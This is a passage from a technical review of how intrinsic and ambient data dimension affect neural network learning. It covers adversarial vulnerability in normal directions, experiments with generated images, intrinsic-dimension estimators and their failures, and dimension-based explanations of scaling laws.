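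The permitted distance from the manifold also shrinks in proportion to the approximation error as the network grows. For any fixed amount of noise, the theorem therefore stops applying once the sample is large enough.

### A dimension that grows with the sample

Data may also lie near a manifold without a fixed limit on their distance from it. In *Effective Minkowski Dimension of Deep Nonparametric Regression* (2023), Zhang, Chen and colleagues ignore a small share of the data and count the cubes of side r needed to cover the rest. If this takes r^(−p) cubes, p is the effective Minkowski dimension at that scale. The ignored share adds little to the average error because the target and the network both have bounded values.

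The main example is Gaussian data that vary in all D directions, with standard deviation 1 in the first, 1/2 in the second, 1/4 in the third and so on. At r = 1/8, covering the data takes about 8 cubes along the first direction, 4 along the second, 2 along the third and one along each of the others. The total is 8 × 4 × 2 = 64, ignoring constants. At r = 1/16 it is 16 × 8 × 4 × 2 = 1,024. Each halving of r brings in another direction, so the effective dimension rises with the required accuracy.

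If the standard deviation in the i-th direction falls like e^(−θi), the effective dimension at n examples is √(log n/θ). In the halving example, θ is log 2, so the effective dimension is 4.5 for a million examples and 6.3 for a trillion. It would reach D = 4,096 only at about 10^5,000,000 examples.

The bound on the squared error is roughly n^(−2s/(2s+p)), except that the theorem multiplies the exponent by 1 − η, where η must be at least log(log n)/√(θ log n). For a million examples, η is 0.85. With s = 1, this raises the bound from 0.014 to about 0.5, even before logarithmic factors.

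Slower decay is much less favourable. If the standard deviations fall like i^(−ω) with ω > 1, the effective dimension is n^((1+1/ω)/ω), capped at D. For a million examples, this is about 5 when ω = 10. When ω = 2 it exceeds 30,000, which is more than the heart pictures' D, so their effective dimension would be D. Photographs decay more slowly still. The power of natural images falls like 1/f² with spatial frequency f, according to *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026). The number of frequencies below f grows like f², so the variance in the i-th direction falls roughly like 1/i. This means ω = 1/2, which the Gaussian theorem doesn't cover. Photographs may still have a low effective dimension, because they are not Gaussian and a curved manifold can spread its variance over many directions.

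D also appears as a polynomial factor in the error bound. The network in the proof takes a maximum over 5^D groups of cubes, or about 10^2,863 for the heart pictures. Most of these groups must be empty, so a more careful construction could probably skip them.

### Changes in the normal directions

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, often too little for people to notice, so that a classifier mislabels it. A classifier can make no errors on the manifold and still be vulnerable to such changes. Suppose the last pixel is black in every training picture. A linear classifier can then give that pixel any weight without affecting its training loss. If the weight is 100, brightening the pixel by 0.01 changes the classifier's output by 1.

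At each point of a d-dimensional manifold, D − d directions are perpendicular, or normal, to it. The heart pictures have 4,092 normal directions. Data that lie in a flat subspace contain no information about how labels should change in these directions. On a curved manifold, the normal directions change from point to point, so data from one region can partly constrain the classifier in another. But Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, argue that the decision boundaries of trained networks run very close to the image manifold, so a small step off it can cross the boundary.

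Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, require a classifier to be right throughout a tube of radius ε around the manifold. They compare the tube's volume with that of the balls of radius ε around n training examples. The balls fill at most a share of about

(2π/(D − d))^(d/2) × nε^d/V

of the tube, where V is the manifold's volume. With D = 4,096, d = 4, V = 1 and ε = 0.1, about 10,000 well-placed examples are enough to cover the manifold. Yet the balls around a million examples fill at most 0.02% of the tube. In high dimensions, almost all of the tube's volume is near its outer surface. A point there is already nearly ε from the manifold, so it is outside every ball unless an example lies almost directly beneath it.

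A method guaranteed to be correct only inside these balls therefore needs a number of examples that grows at least as fast as (D − d)^(d/2). Such a method is a simplified model of adversarial training, which trains a network on the most harmful small changes to each example.

Nearest-neighbour classification avoids this problem. If R is half the gap between the classes, every point in the tube gets the right label when each point of the manifold has a training example within 2(R − ε). This condition doesn't depend on D. A step perpendicular to a flat manifold lengthens the distance to every example on it without changing which one is closest. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell also prove that the ball-based method can need at least 2^(d/2) times as many examples as nearest neighbours. A large D − d therefore gives an attacker many directions to try, but whether they work depends on how the classifier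 behaves away from the data.

### What training does to the normal weights

Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, analyse a network with one hidden layer whose output weights stay fixed. Each training step adds a combination of training inputs to a hidden neuron's weights. If all the inputs lie in a linear subspace, the part of those weights perpendicular to the subspace never changes from its random starting value, so the output remains sensitive to input changes in those directions.

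They prove that a perturbation normal to the subspace can change the predicted label, and that its length is at most

8√2 × |f(x)| × (m/k) × √(D/(D − d)).

Here f(x) is the network's output, m is the number of neurons, and k is the number of active neurons that push the output towards the other label. The same perturbation direction works for many inputs. The last factor is 1.4 when half the directions are normal and almost 1 when nearly all are, so once nearly all directions are normal, increasing D further barely shortens the perturbation. But the length of an image vector grows like √D if its pixel values stay the same size, so the perturbation becomes smaller relative to the image.

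The theorem also requires D − d to be at least 32(m − 1) log(m²D). For the dimensions of the heart pictures, this limits the network to ten neurons. A related theorem, which shows only that the output is sensitive to changes normal to the manifold, has no such limit.

Haldar, Xing and Song (2024) object in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability* that this vulnerability disappears if training continues long enough. When both layers train to convergence, the weights approach a combination of the training inputs, and the random normal component becomes negligible. In their model, the data form several clusters, each with its own small random shift in all D directions. The shifts help identify the labels, so the network learns weights in the normal directions.

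In this model the network labels almost all new examples correctly, but small changes in the normal directions fool it. As D grows with d fixed, the bound on the total length of such a change levels off, while the bound on the change to any single pixel goes to zero. If the shifts have a variance of order d/D per pixel, quadrupling the number of pixels roughly halves the required change per pixel. However, with two clusters, the formal assumptions require d to be well into the thousands, because the shifts' total variance in the normal directions must exceed about 2,900 and also be small compared with d.

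Experiments are therefore better evidence for realistic dimensions. Haldar and colleagues added grey borders of different widths to handwritten digits, which raises D without changing the distances between pictures. Wider borders made a convolutional network easier to fool, even when the researchers limited the total length of the change. They also trained networks to tell dogs from churches at three resolutions, from 64 by 64 to 320 by 320 pixels. The estimated intrinsic dimension stayed at about 30 and every network reached 99% accuracy, but the same change per pixel fooled the higher-resolution networks more easily.

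### Can training control the normal directions?

Melamed and colleagues also prove that starting from smaller weights or adding weight decay can make a network more robust in their setting. Without weight decay, the normal component of the weights stays at its starting value, so starting with weights ten times smaller makes the output ten times less sensitive in the normal directions. Weight decay shrinks the normal component at every step. If each step reduces it by 0.01%, less than 1% remains after 50,000 steps. Their experiments suggest that both effects may extend to deeper networks.

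When Haldar and colleagues tried the same two changes on simulated clusters, robustness improved only slightly. The results are compatible because weights in the normal directions don't help to fit training data in a flat subspace, so a small amount of weight decay can remove them, whereas with shifted clusters they help to fit the labels.

Adding random noise to the training inputs has a similar effect to weight decay. For a linear model with squared loss, independent noise of variance σ² in each pixel increases the expected loss by σ² times the sum of the squared weights. But random noise is much easier to tolerate than a deliberate change. If a linear classifier mislabels 1% of the noisy versions of a picture, its boundary is 2.3σ away from that picture. For D = 4,096, the noise typically has length 64σ, so an attacker needs a change only about one twenty-seventh as long.

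Haldar and colleagues suggest that adversarial training works because it fills a D-dimensional region around the data, which removes the difference between d and D. They add that learning from such data requires many more examples, which agrees with Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's volume calculation.

Closing the gap may not be enough if d itself is large. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, studied two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, where only one direction is normal to the data. They proved that, for any model, the error rate limits how far the average point can be from the nearest error. On a unit sphere of this dimension, an error rate of 1% puts a typical point within about 0.1 of an error, while two random points are about 1.4 apart. These errors lie on the manifold, so a guarantee of low average error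 covers them, but the error rate would have to be extremely low to keep them far from most inputs.

### The size of a robust network

Robustness can also require a much larger network. Li, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult*, assume a gap between the two classes, so that a robust classifier exists. They then ask how many weights a ReLU network needs to represent one:

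- To label N training examples correctly under every small change, about N × D weights are enough, up to logarithms. For 50,000 colour pictures of 32 by 32 pixels, this is about 150 million.
- To label new examples robustly, the number of weights must be exponential in D in the worst case, even if a flat boundary separates the classes.
- If the data lie on a d-dimensional manifold, a number exponential in d is enough, but it is still necessary in the worst case.

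Robust classification can be much harder than ordinary classification. For example, suppose many points are spread over a flat surface, with one class shifted slightly above it and the other slightly below. A single neuron can separate the classes. But if an attacker can push each point back to the surface, the classifier has to give the right label at every original position, and the labels there can follow any pattern. A (D − 1)-dimensional surface has room for exponentially many well-separated points, and a network needs many weights to be able to represent every pattern of labels on them.

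A manifold therefore helps with robustness in the same way that it helps with ordinary approximation, by replacing D with d in the exponent. Neither lower bound shows that photographs are as hard as the worst case. But Li and colleagues suggest that network size may explain why adversarial training can reach nearly 100% robust accuracy on training examples but do much worse on new ones.

### How much of the cube a network assigns to each class

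In March 2026, Salvatore and colleagues measured how networks behave far from the data. For each class, they considered the set of all inputs that a network assigns to that class with probability above 0.9. To sample this set, they started from random noise and adjusted the pixels by gradient ascent until the class's probability passed 0.9.

They estimated the dimension of the samples by the participation ratio, which is the square of the sum of the variances along the principal directions, divided by the sum of their squares. If the variance is spread equally over k directions, the ratio is k. CIFAR-10 is a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The model CLIP scores how well an image matches a text, so for CLIP they used a high matching score in place of the probability.

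| Network and images | D | Natural images of a class | Inputs the network assigns to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | about 10 | about 3,060 |
| Most robust networks, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | about 10 | about 250 |
| Standard network, ImageNet | 150,528 | about 20 | over 130,000 |
| CLIP, indoor and outdoor scenes | 150,528 | about 20 | over 135,000 |

A second estimator, based on distances to the two nearest neighbours, gave a dimension of at least 500 for the standard CIFAR-10 network and about 20 for natural images. Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, the more robust ones had sets with lower dimensions, and random images were further from those sets. Most samples from the sets looked like noise. Only the most robust networks produced a few recognisable animals, in classes with unusually low dimensions.

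The measurements don't establish Salvatore and colleagues' conclusion that this excess dimension is the source of adversarial examples. For any continuous network, a small enough change to an input in the set keeps the probability above 0.9, so the set always has dimension D in the strict sense, even if the network is robust. The set of all pictures that a person would call a cat also has dimension D, since people tolerate slight noise. But Salvatore and colleagues compare the network's set with photographs in a dataset, which are only a small part of what people would recognise.

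The sampling method also affects the result. Random noise has a participation ratio close to D, so if a slight change to the noise is enough to make a network confident, the samples keep almost the full dimension. A high value may therefore mostly reflect how easily small changes fool the network, which would also explain the correlation with robustness. The measurements still show how weakly training on natural images can constrain a network elsewhere in the cube. For CLIP, a string of random letters gave about the same dimension as "a photo of a bedroom".

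## Experiments and measurements on synthetic and real data

The bounds in the earlier sections are for the worst case, so experiments are needed to measure how much d and D matter for ordinary networks. Researchers can build data with a chosen dimension, which isolates the effect of d, but such data are usually simple. They can also estimate the dimension of existing datasets and compare it with how easily networks learn them. The reliability of this comparison is limited by that of the estimate of d, and it shows only a correlation because real datasets differ in many other ways.

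### Generated photographs

In *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021) used BigGAN, a network that turns 128 random numbers, called latent variables, into a realistic picture. If all but 16 of these numbers stay at zero, the pictures have an intrinsic dimension of at most 16.

They made four datasets with 16, 32, 64 and 128 free latent variables. Each contained pictures of two dog breeds, basenjis and beagles, at 32 by 32 pixels with three colour channels, so D was always 3,072. They trained ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer convolutional network, on samples of increasing size, each time until it fitted every training example, and measured its error on 1,700 test pictures. On datasets with more free latent variables, the network needed more examples to reach the same test error.

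Resizing the pictures to between 16 by 16 and 256 by 256 pixels, while keeping all 128 latent variables, varied the ambient dimension D from 768 to 196,608. The number of examples needed barely changed.

Both results are in the direction the theorems predict. Pope and colleagues did not fit a growth rate, so the experiment does not test the exponents. It does suggest that the number of examples needed grows much more slowly than in the worst case. If each extra dimension doubled that number, going from 16 to 128 dimensions would multiply it by about 5 × 10^33, and the network could not have learned the 128-dimensional dataset.

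The design has two weaknesses. First, freeing more latent variables also makes the pictures more varied, which may increase the manifold's volume and bring the two breeds closer together. Second, the resizing method copies or drops pixels, so a larger picture contains no new detail. Copying pixels stretches all distances equally, which leaves the ratio V/τ^d, and so the number of patches in the chart-based bounds, unchanged. The experiment therefore shows that redundant pixels are harmless, but it does not show that extra pixels containing noise or fine detail would be harmless too.

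Two further experiments changed the intrinsic dimension d of existing images. Adding random noise to CIFAR-10 images in 256 to 2,560 directions increased the number of examples needed for learning, and noise in more directions mostly increased it further. The other experiment used FONTS, a dataset of letters in different typefaces, where shifting, scaling, rotating and shearing the letters each add to the intrinsic dimension. Learning generally took more examples when the dataset included more of these transformations.

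### Entangled classes

Pope and colleagues did not control the shape of the boundary between the classes in their data, but Kienitz, Komendantskaya and Lones (2022) varied it directly in *The Effect of Manifold Entanglement and Intrinsic Dimensionality on Learning*. Kienitz and colleagues define the entanglement of two classes as the number of connected flat pieces needed to separate them.

Their first dataset is two intertwined spirals in a plane, which become more entangled as they wind further. In the second, a staircase-shaped boundary with one to five steps separates the classes. They added up to ten columns of random numbers to raise d and up to ten columns of zeros to raise D, then rotated the data so that the zeros disappeared. For each of 605 combinations, they measured how many training examples a fully connected ReLU network needed to reach a set accuracy, and fitted a linear regression.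 The table shows each coefficient multiplied by the range of its factor.

| Change over the whole range | Spirals, extra examples | Staircase, extra examples |
|---|---|---|
| Entanglement, lowest to highest | 168 | 109 |
| Ten more intrinsic dimensions | 101 | 62 |
| Ten more columns of zeros | 5 (not significant) | −18 |

Kienitz and colleagues conclude that entanglement is the main factor. But their coefficients measure the effect per unit, and a unit of winding is not comparable with a dimension. Over the ranges they tested, the effect of entanglement was a little less than twice that of intrinsic dimension. They suggest that the small negative effect of the zeros on the staircase data may come from that dataset's topology, which consists of separate flat pieces, but they did not test this.

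A low intrinsic dimension helped most when the classes were hard to separate. For the three least wound pairs of spirals, an extra intrinsic dimension barely changed the number of examples needed. It added about 16 examples for the next pair and about 33 for the most tightly wound pair. With the staircase, an extra intrinsic dimension added about 3 examples when the boundary was straight and 6 to 8 when it had steps.

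The label in these datasets depends on only two hidden coordinates, and the added dimensions are noise. The modest increase here does not contradict the theorems, because their exponential growth with d applies to targets that may vary in every intrinsic direction.

On real images, Kienitz and colleagues trained a convolutional network to tell 8s from 9s in SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, and cats from dogs in CIFAR-10. To reduce entanglement, they replaced the training pictures closest to the class boundary with noisy copies of easier ones. To raise d, they added as many as 150 dimensions of noise. The network needed a larger share of the available examples on the original pictures than on a set with 90% replaced. The difference was about 8 percentage points for SVHN and 10 for CIFAR-10. Adding 150 noise dimensions to the original pictures raised the share needed by about 5 points,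 but had no significant effect once 90% were replaced. Replacing pictures changes both the boundary's shape and the number of examples near it, so the experiment also resembles a test of the noise condition from the section on statistical theorems.

These results cast doubt on a comparison of real datasets by Pope and colleagues. Using pairs of classes from MNIST, SVHN, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, all at 32 by 32 pixels, they found that the number of examples needed mostly rose with the estimated intrinsic dimension. But Kienitz and colleagues found that entanglement also rises from MNIST to SVHN to CIFAR-10, so either property could explain why some datasets need more examples than others.

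### Fitting a manifold of known shape

The theorems also depend on reach and volume, which neither of these studies measured. Koulakis and Seibold built their heart, square and ellipse pictures to measure these quantities. They also extended COIL-20, a set of photographs of 20 objects on a turntable, by rotating and scaling each picture. The extended set combines 18 views, 16 rotations and 16 sizes for each object, for a total of 92,160 pictures with d = 3 and D = 4,096.

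Because the pictures form a regular grid, the differences between neighbours show how the manifold stretches and bends, which is enough to compute its volume, curvature and reach. This method was much more accurate than a general-purpose estimator on spheres and other surfaces of known curvature. The exact values for the pictures are unknown, but refining the grid changed the estimated volume only slightly. The curvature and reach estimates were less stable, partly because very small movements mostly reveal pixel artefacts.

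Koulakis and Seibold then tested how quickly the error of a fitted manifold falls as the number of samples grows. For each test picture, the main method finds the nearest training pictures, fits a flat d-dimensional plane to them and measures the distance from the test picture to the plane. The error is the largest such distance. The table compares the measured exponents with 2/(2+d), the exponent of the minimax rate described earlier, and with 1/d, the exponent from an upper bound by Fefferman and co-workers.

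| Data and method | d | 2/(2+d) | 1/d | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites, planes | 1 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.48 |
| dSprites, planes | 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| dSprites, planes | 3 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| dSprites, planes | 4 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| COIL-20, planes | 3 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| dSprites, neural network | 4 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| Sphere, planes | 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
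| Torus, planes | 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.82 |

Koulakis and Seibold describe 1/d as the better match. This is true for the pictures with d = 3 and d = 4, but not for those with d = 1. At d = 2 the two formulas give the same value. The exponents for the pictures are all below the values from both formulas, while those for the sphere and torus are well above them.

The high values arise because a flat plane fitted to neighbours at distance r misses a smooth surface by about r². Since r shrinks like n^(−1/d), the exponent without noise should be about 2/d, or 1 for a surface. The exponents may be lower for the pictures because of their sharp edges. If the distance between two pictures grows like the square root of how far the shape moves, as it does for unblurred shapes, the exponent would be about 1/(2d). This gives 0.5 and 0.25 for the first two rows, close to the measured values, but it is too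 low for d = 3 and d = 4.

The neural network is a β-VAE, which compresses each picture into ten numbers and reconstructs it. Its error falls with the number of pictures at an exponent of 0.11, so halving the error takes over 500 times as many pictures, compared with 8 times at the minimax rate. A single power law also fits its errors poorly. These experiments test manifold fitting, not classification, and a classifier may not need an accurate manifold. Koulakis and Seibold suggest using the same data to test classification bounds.

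### Topology and network size

A few experiments have studied the number of connected pieces and holes in the data, which Betti numbers count, instead of its dimension. In *On Characterizing the Capacity of Neural Networks using Algebraic Topology* (2018), Guss and Salakhutdinov trained networks of many sizes on synthetic classes with known Betti numbers. Networks began to reproduce the topology of a class only above a certain size, and this size increased with the topology's complexity. In 2020, Naitzat and co-workers measured the Betti numbers of each class through the layers of accurate classifiers and found that these numbers fell until the class was close to a single piece without holes.

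These experiments support the idea that topology affects how large a network needs to be, but they do not test Yao and colleagues' bound, in which the topological term is much smaller than the other terms. A simpler topology also doesn't imply a simpler geometry. In Koulakis and Seibold's β-VAE, the distance between classes grew towards the middle of the network, but the manifolds became more curved and their reach fell.

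### Estimating the dimension of real images

For photographs, nobody knows d, so researchers estimate it from the distances between pictures. Pope and colleagues used a method that Levina and Bickel proposed in 2005. Let T_j(x) be the distance from picture x to its j-th nearest neighbour. The estimate at x from k neighbours is

d̂(x) = [ (1/(k−1)) × Σ log(T_k(x)/T_j(x)) ]^(−1),

where the sum runs from j = 1 to k − 1. To combine the pictures, they average the values of 1/d̂(x) and invert the result.

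The method works because volume in d dimensions grows like r^d. If samples are spread evenly around x, a fraction u^d of the neighbours within distance r are also within distance ur. On a curve (d = 1), half of them are within r/2, but when d = 10 only one in 1,024 is. In high dimensions the nearest neighbours are therefore almost equally far from x, so the logarithms are small and the estimate is large. For example, distances of 0.4, 0.7 and 1 to the three nearest neighbours give an estimate of 1.6, while 0.8, 0.9 and 1 give 6.1.

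Pope and colleagues reported these estimates in 2021:

| Dataset | k = 3 | k = 5 | k = 10 | k = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 7 | 11 | 12 | 13 |
| SVHN | 9 | 14 | 18 | 19 |
| CIFAR-100 | 11 | 18 | 22 | 23 |
| CIFAR-10 | 13 | 21 | 25 | 26 |
| CelebA (faces) | 9 | 17 | 24 | 26 |
| MS-COCO (everyday scenes) | 22 | 33 | 37 | 36 |
| ImageNet | 26 | 38 | 43 | 43 |

The last figure is the d = 43 used earlier for the bounds at the scale of ImageNet.

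Much of the rise with k looks like an artefact of the calculation, though Pope and colleagues attribute it to a known bias of the method. On a smooth, evenly sampled manifold, the formula above should give about the same answer for every k. Yet for BigGAN images with two free latent variables, their estimate doubles from 1.1 at k = 3 to 2.2 at k = 20. A common variant of the method divides by k − 2 instead of k − 1, which would produce this pattern because it halves the estimate at k = 3 but lowers it by only 5% at k = 20. Reversing this change gives 52, 51, 48 and 45 for ImageNet and between 26 and 28 for CIFAR-10 at every k. If this explanation is right, the choice of k matters much less than it appears to in the table.

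### How far to trust the estimates

The generated pictures also provide a check, since their true dimension cannot exceed the number of free latent variables. With k = 20 and 10,000 pictures of basenjis, the estimates were:

| Free latent variables | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated dimension | 2.2 | 5.5 | 11.8 | 19.0 | 27.9 | 31.9 | 31.3 |

With 16 or fewer variables, the estimates exceed the highest possible true dimension. With more than 32, they level off, either because BigGAN makes little use of the additional variables or because the method cannot detect higher dimensions.

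There is good evidence that the method fails in high dimensions. In April 2026, Schulte and Rügamer tested it on 5,000 points spread evenly inside balls of known dimension. The estimates were too low, and the error grew rapidly with the true dimension. In Pope and colleagues' noise experiment, pictures with 2,560 dimensions of noise likewise had an estimated dimension of at most 197.

Dimension estimates based on nearest neighbours can be too low because the neighbours are not close enough. With n points in a region of width 1, a typical gap is about n^(−1/d), which is 0.84 for 5,000 points in 50 dimensions. A ball of that radius covers much of the region and extends beyond its edges, so the rule that volume grows like r^d no longer holds. For ImageNet's 1.2 million photographs and an estimated d of 43, the gap is still 0.72. If sampling is the main source of error, ImageNet's true dimension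 could be well above 43.

The ambient dimension D does not seem to cause the error. When Schulte and Rügamer kept the intrinsic dimension d at 50 and varied D, the estimates hardly changed.

Other estimators disagree much more. Pope and colleagues estimated the dimension of CIFAR-10 as 7 with a method based on paths between neighbours, 11 with TwoNN (which uses only the two nearest neighbours), 21 with their method at k = 5, and 96 with GeoMLE (which tries to correct for curvature and uneven sampling). At the rate n^(−2/(2+d)), reducing the squared error to 0.1 takes about 30,000 examples if d = 7 and 10^49 if d = 96. TwoNN even gives MNIST a higher dimension than CIFAR-100. Pope and colleagues preferred their method because it came closest to 10 on generated pictures with ten free variables, but that result is weak evidence of its accuracy at dimensions of 40 or more.

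Schulte and Rügamer's main criticism concerns intrinsic-dimension estimates for the layers inside a network. In the early layers of the language models they studied, the distances to near and far neighbours grew by similar amounts from layer to layer, so their ratios moved towards 1 and the estimates rose falsely. The estimates also followed the same pattern as entropy, a measure of how evenly the variance is spread over different directions. Schulte and Rügamer do not claim that estimates for raw images are meaningless, but those estimates use the same distance ratios.

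The estimators can also return a number when no dimension exists. *Symmetry without a manifold* (2026) gives the example of modular addition, in which a network adds two numbers and keeps the remainder. The data are a finite set of points related by symmetry, yet a small perturbation is enough to produce a plausible estimate. The paper recommends checking whether the distance ratios follow the distribution the method assumes, and whether the estimate stays the same at other distance scales.

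### One dataset, several dimensions

A single dimension estimate for a whole dataset also hides differences within it. In *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data* (2022), Brown, Caterini and colleagues propose that images lie on several separate manifolds, each with its own dimension. The usual manifold hypothesis is the special case in which all the dimensions are equal. According to Schulte and Rügamer's summary of the evidence, images of the same class seem to form a connected set, different classes seem to be disconnected, and the estimated dimension varies from class to class. The estimates by Kiani and colleagues, mentioned earlier, also vary between types of clothing.

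When classes differ in intrinsic dimension, the class with the highest dimension can dominate the error. Suppose that, of one million examples, half lie on a manifold with d = 5 and half on one with d = 15. At the rate n^(−2/(2+d)), the squared error is about 0.02 on the first and 0.21 on the second, so the second contributes 90% of the total.

The dimension may also depend on the scale. In *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, Sharma and Kaplan (2020) estimated the dimension of the internal representations of GPT-2, an early language model. It was about 7 within one passage of 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words), but above 90 across different passages.

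### Reading the dimension from scaling laws

Instead of measuring distances, one can look at how quickly a network improves. With enough data, the loss often falls in proportion to N^(−α), where N is the number of weights. Sharma and Kaplan derive α from the dimension of the data as follows:

1. A ReLU network computes a function made of flat pieces, and they assume that it can adjust about N of them independently.
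2. If N pieces cover a d-dimensional manifold, each has a width h of about N^(−1/d).
3. Within a piece, a smooth target differs from a flat function by about h².
4. The squared error is therefore about h⁴, or N^(−4/d), so α = 4/d.

This is the earlier approximation rate W^(−2s/d) with s = 2. With d = 4, using ten times as many weights reduces the loss by a factor of ten, but with d = 43 it reduces the loss by only about 19%. The same argument applies when a network of unlimited size is trained on n noise-free examples, because the pieces are then about as wide as the gaps between examples. According to *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (Bahri et al., 2021), d controls the exponent whether data or network size is the bottleneck.

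*Effects of Data Geometry in Early Deep Learning*, by Tiwari and Konidaris, makes the first step more plausible. They prove that, for untrained ReLU networks, the density of boundaries between flat pieces, measured along the manifold, is at most proportional to the number of neurons. In their experiments, the number of pieces on the manifold did not grow exponentially with D.

Sharma and Kaplan tested the formula by training "student" networks to copy a random "teacher" network. The teacher had 20 inputs, of which between 2 and 19 were active, and the students received unlimited data. They estimated d from the students' last hidden layer, and their estimates were close to 4/α throughout. When they changed the loss from the squared error to the p-th power of the error, α changed to about 2p/d, as expected from the argument.

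Another of their tests shows that the exponent α depends on the target as well as the data. They added the outputs of two teachers, one with three inputs and one with six. The combined data had a dimension close to the sum of the two, but 4/α matched only the larger of the two dimensions, since a student can learn each part separately. The exponent can therefore be used to estimate d only if the target depends on all the intrinsic directions together.

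### How well the formula fits real data

For a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, Sharma and Kaplan found that 4/α matched the estimated dimension well, although overfitting made the power-law exponent α uncertain. The power laws were less clear on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and SVHN. Sharma and Kaplan also cite results for stronger networks on CIFAR-10, where α was about 0.5 and the estimated dimension about 8, so 4/α again matched the dimension.

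But 8 is the estimated dimension of the network's last hidden layer. For the CIFAR-10 images, Pope and colleagues estimated a dimension of up to 26, which would predict an α of about 0.15. Sharma and Kaplan use the layer's dimension deliberately, because they define the data manifold by the features that matter for the task. Their comparison therefore provides little evidence about whether the dimension of the raw images sets the exponent, and it relies on the layer estimates that Schulte and Rügamer criticise.

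For language models, α was about 0.076, so 4/α is about 53, while the measured dimension was at least 90. Sharma and Kaplan point out that the argument only requires α to be at least 4/d, since simple targets are easier to learn. The measurements satisfy this inequality, but any sufficiently large d would too. In 2024, Havrilla and Liao derived similar exponents for transformers on low-dimensional data and reported close agreement with the language models they trained.

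Bahri and colleagues found that the exponent for the number of examples stayed the same when they merged the classes of an image dataset into broader ones. This suggests that the exponent depends mainly on the images and not on the particular labels.

The clearest recent test uses data whose dimension is known exactly. In *Scaling laws for amplitude surrogates*, Bahl, Bresó-Pla and colleagues (2026) trained networks to predict the amplitude of a particle collision, which determines how likely an outcome is. For collisions that produce a top quark, its antiparticle and a Higgs boson, five numbers determine the amplitude, so d = 5 and the exponents should be at least 4/5 = 0.8. With up to a million examples and networks of 100 to a million weights, the exponent for the number of examples was between 1.7 and 1.9. All but one of the exponents they measured satisfied the bound, and the exception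 came from networks trained on only 100 examples.

The task is regression with almost no noise, so it is only indirect evidence about classifiers. Still, it shows that calculating d from the exponent can be misleading. For the measured exponent of 1.9, the formula 4/α gives a d of about 2, which is too low, probably because amplitudes are very smooth. For a target of smoothness s, the noise-free exponent is 2s/d, and s of about 5 would explain the measured value. The exponent determines only the ratio of smoothness to dimension, so the value of 0.5 for CIFAR-10 could come from d = 8 and s = 2 or from d = 26 and s = 6.5.

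Researchers disagree on the constant relating d to α. *The Hamilton-Jacobi Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) uses d = 2/α, which lowers the estimate for language models from 53 to 26. It treats such values as order-of-magnitude estimates, because measured exponents also depend on optimisation and how well the data cover the manifold. For example, it attributes the difference between two well-known exponents for language models to one study training its large models on too little data.

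### Other causes of the same power laws

A power law can also arise without a manifold. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) lists several proposals. One is that a model learns many separate skills whose frequencies follow Zipf's law, in which the tenth most common skill is about a tenth as common as the first. Larger models or datasets then let the model learn rarer skills, and the loss falls as a power law. Another is that networks store more features than they have dimensions, so the features interfere with one another. Researchers have also found power laws for random walks on graphs, where the data have no obvious power-law structure. The paper itself relates the exponent for language to two statistical properties of text rather than to a dimension.

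Two other tests from 2026 also only partly support the dimensional account. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) studied language models that use only some of their weights for each token, and estimated d from their hidden layers. The theory uses one parameter to describe how the loss falls with both model size and data, but measurements of the two gave somewhat different values for it. In the modular addition experiments of *Symmetry without a manifold*, the exponent was stable at each problem size but differed by a factor of about 1.5 between sizes, which the underlying theory does not predict.
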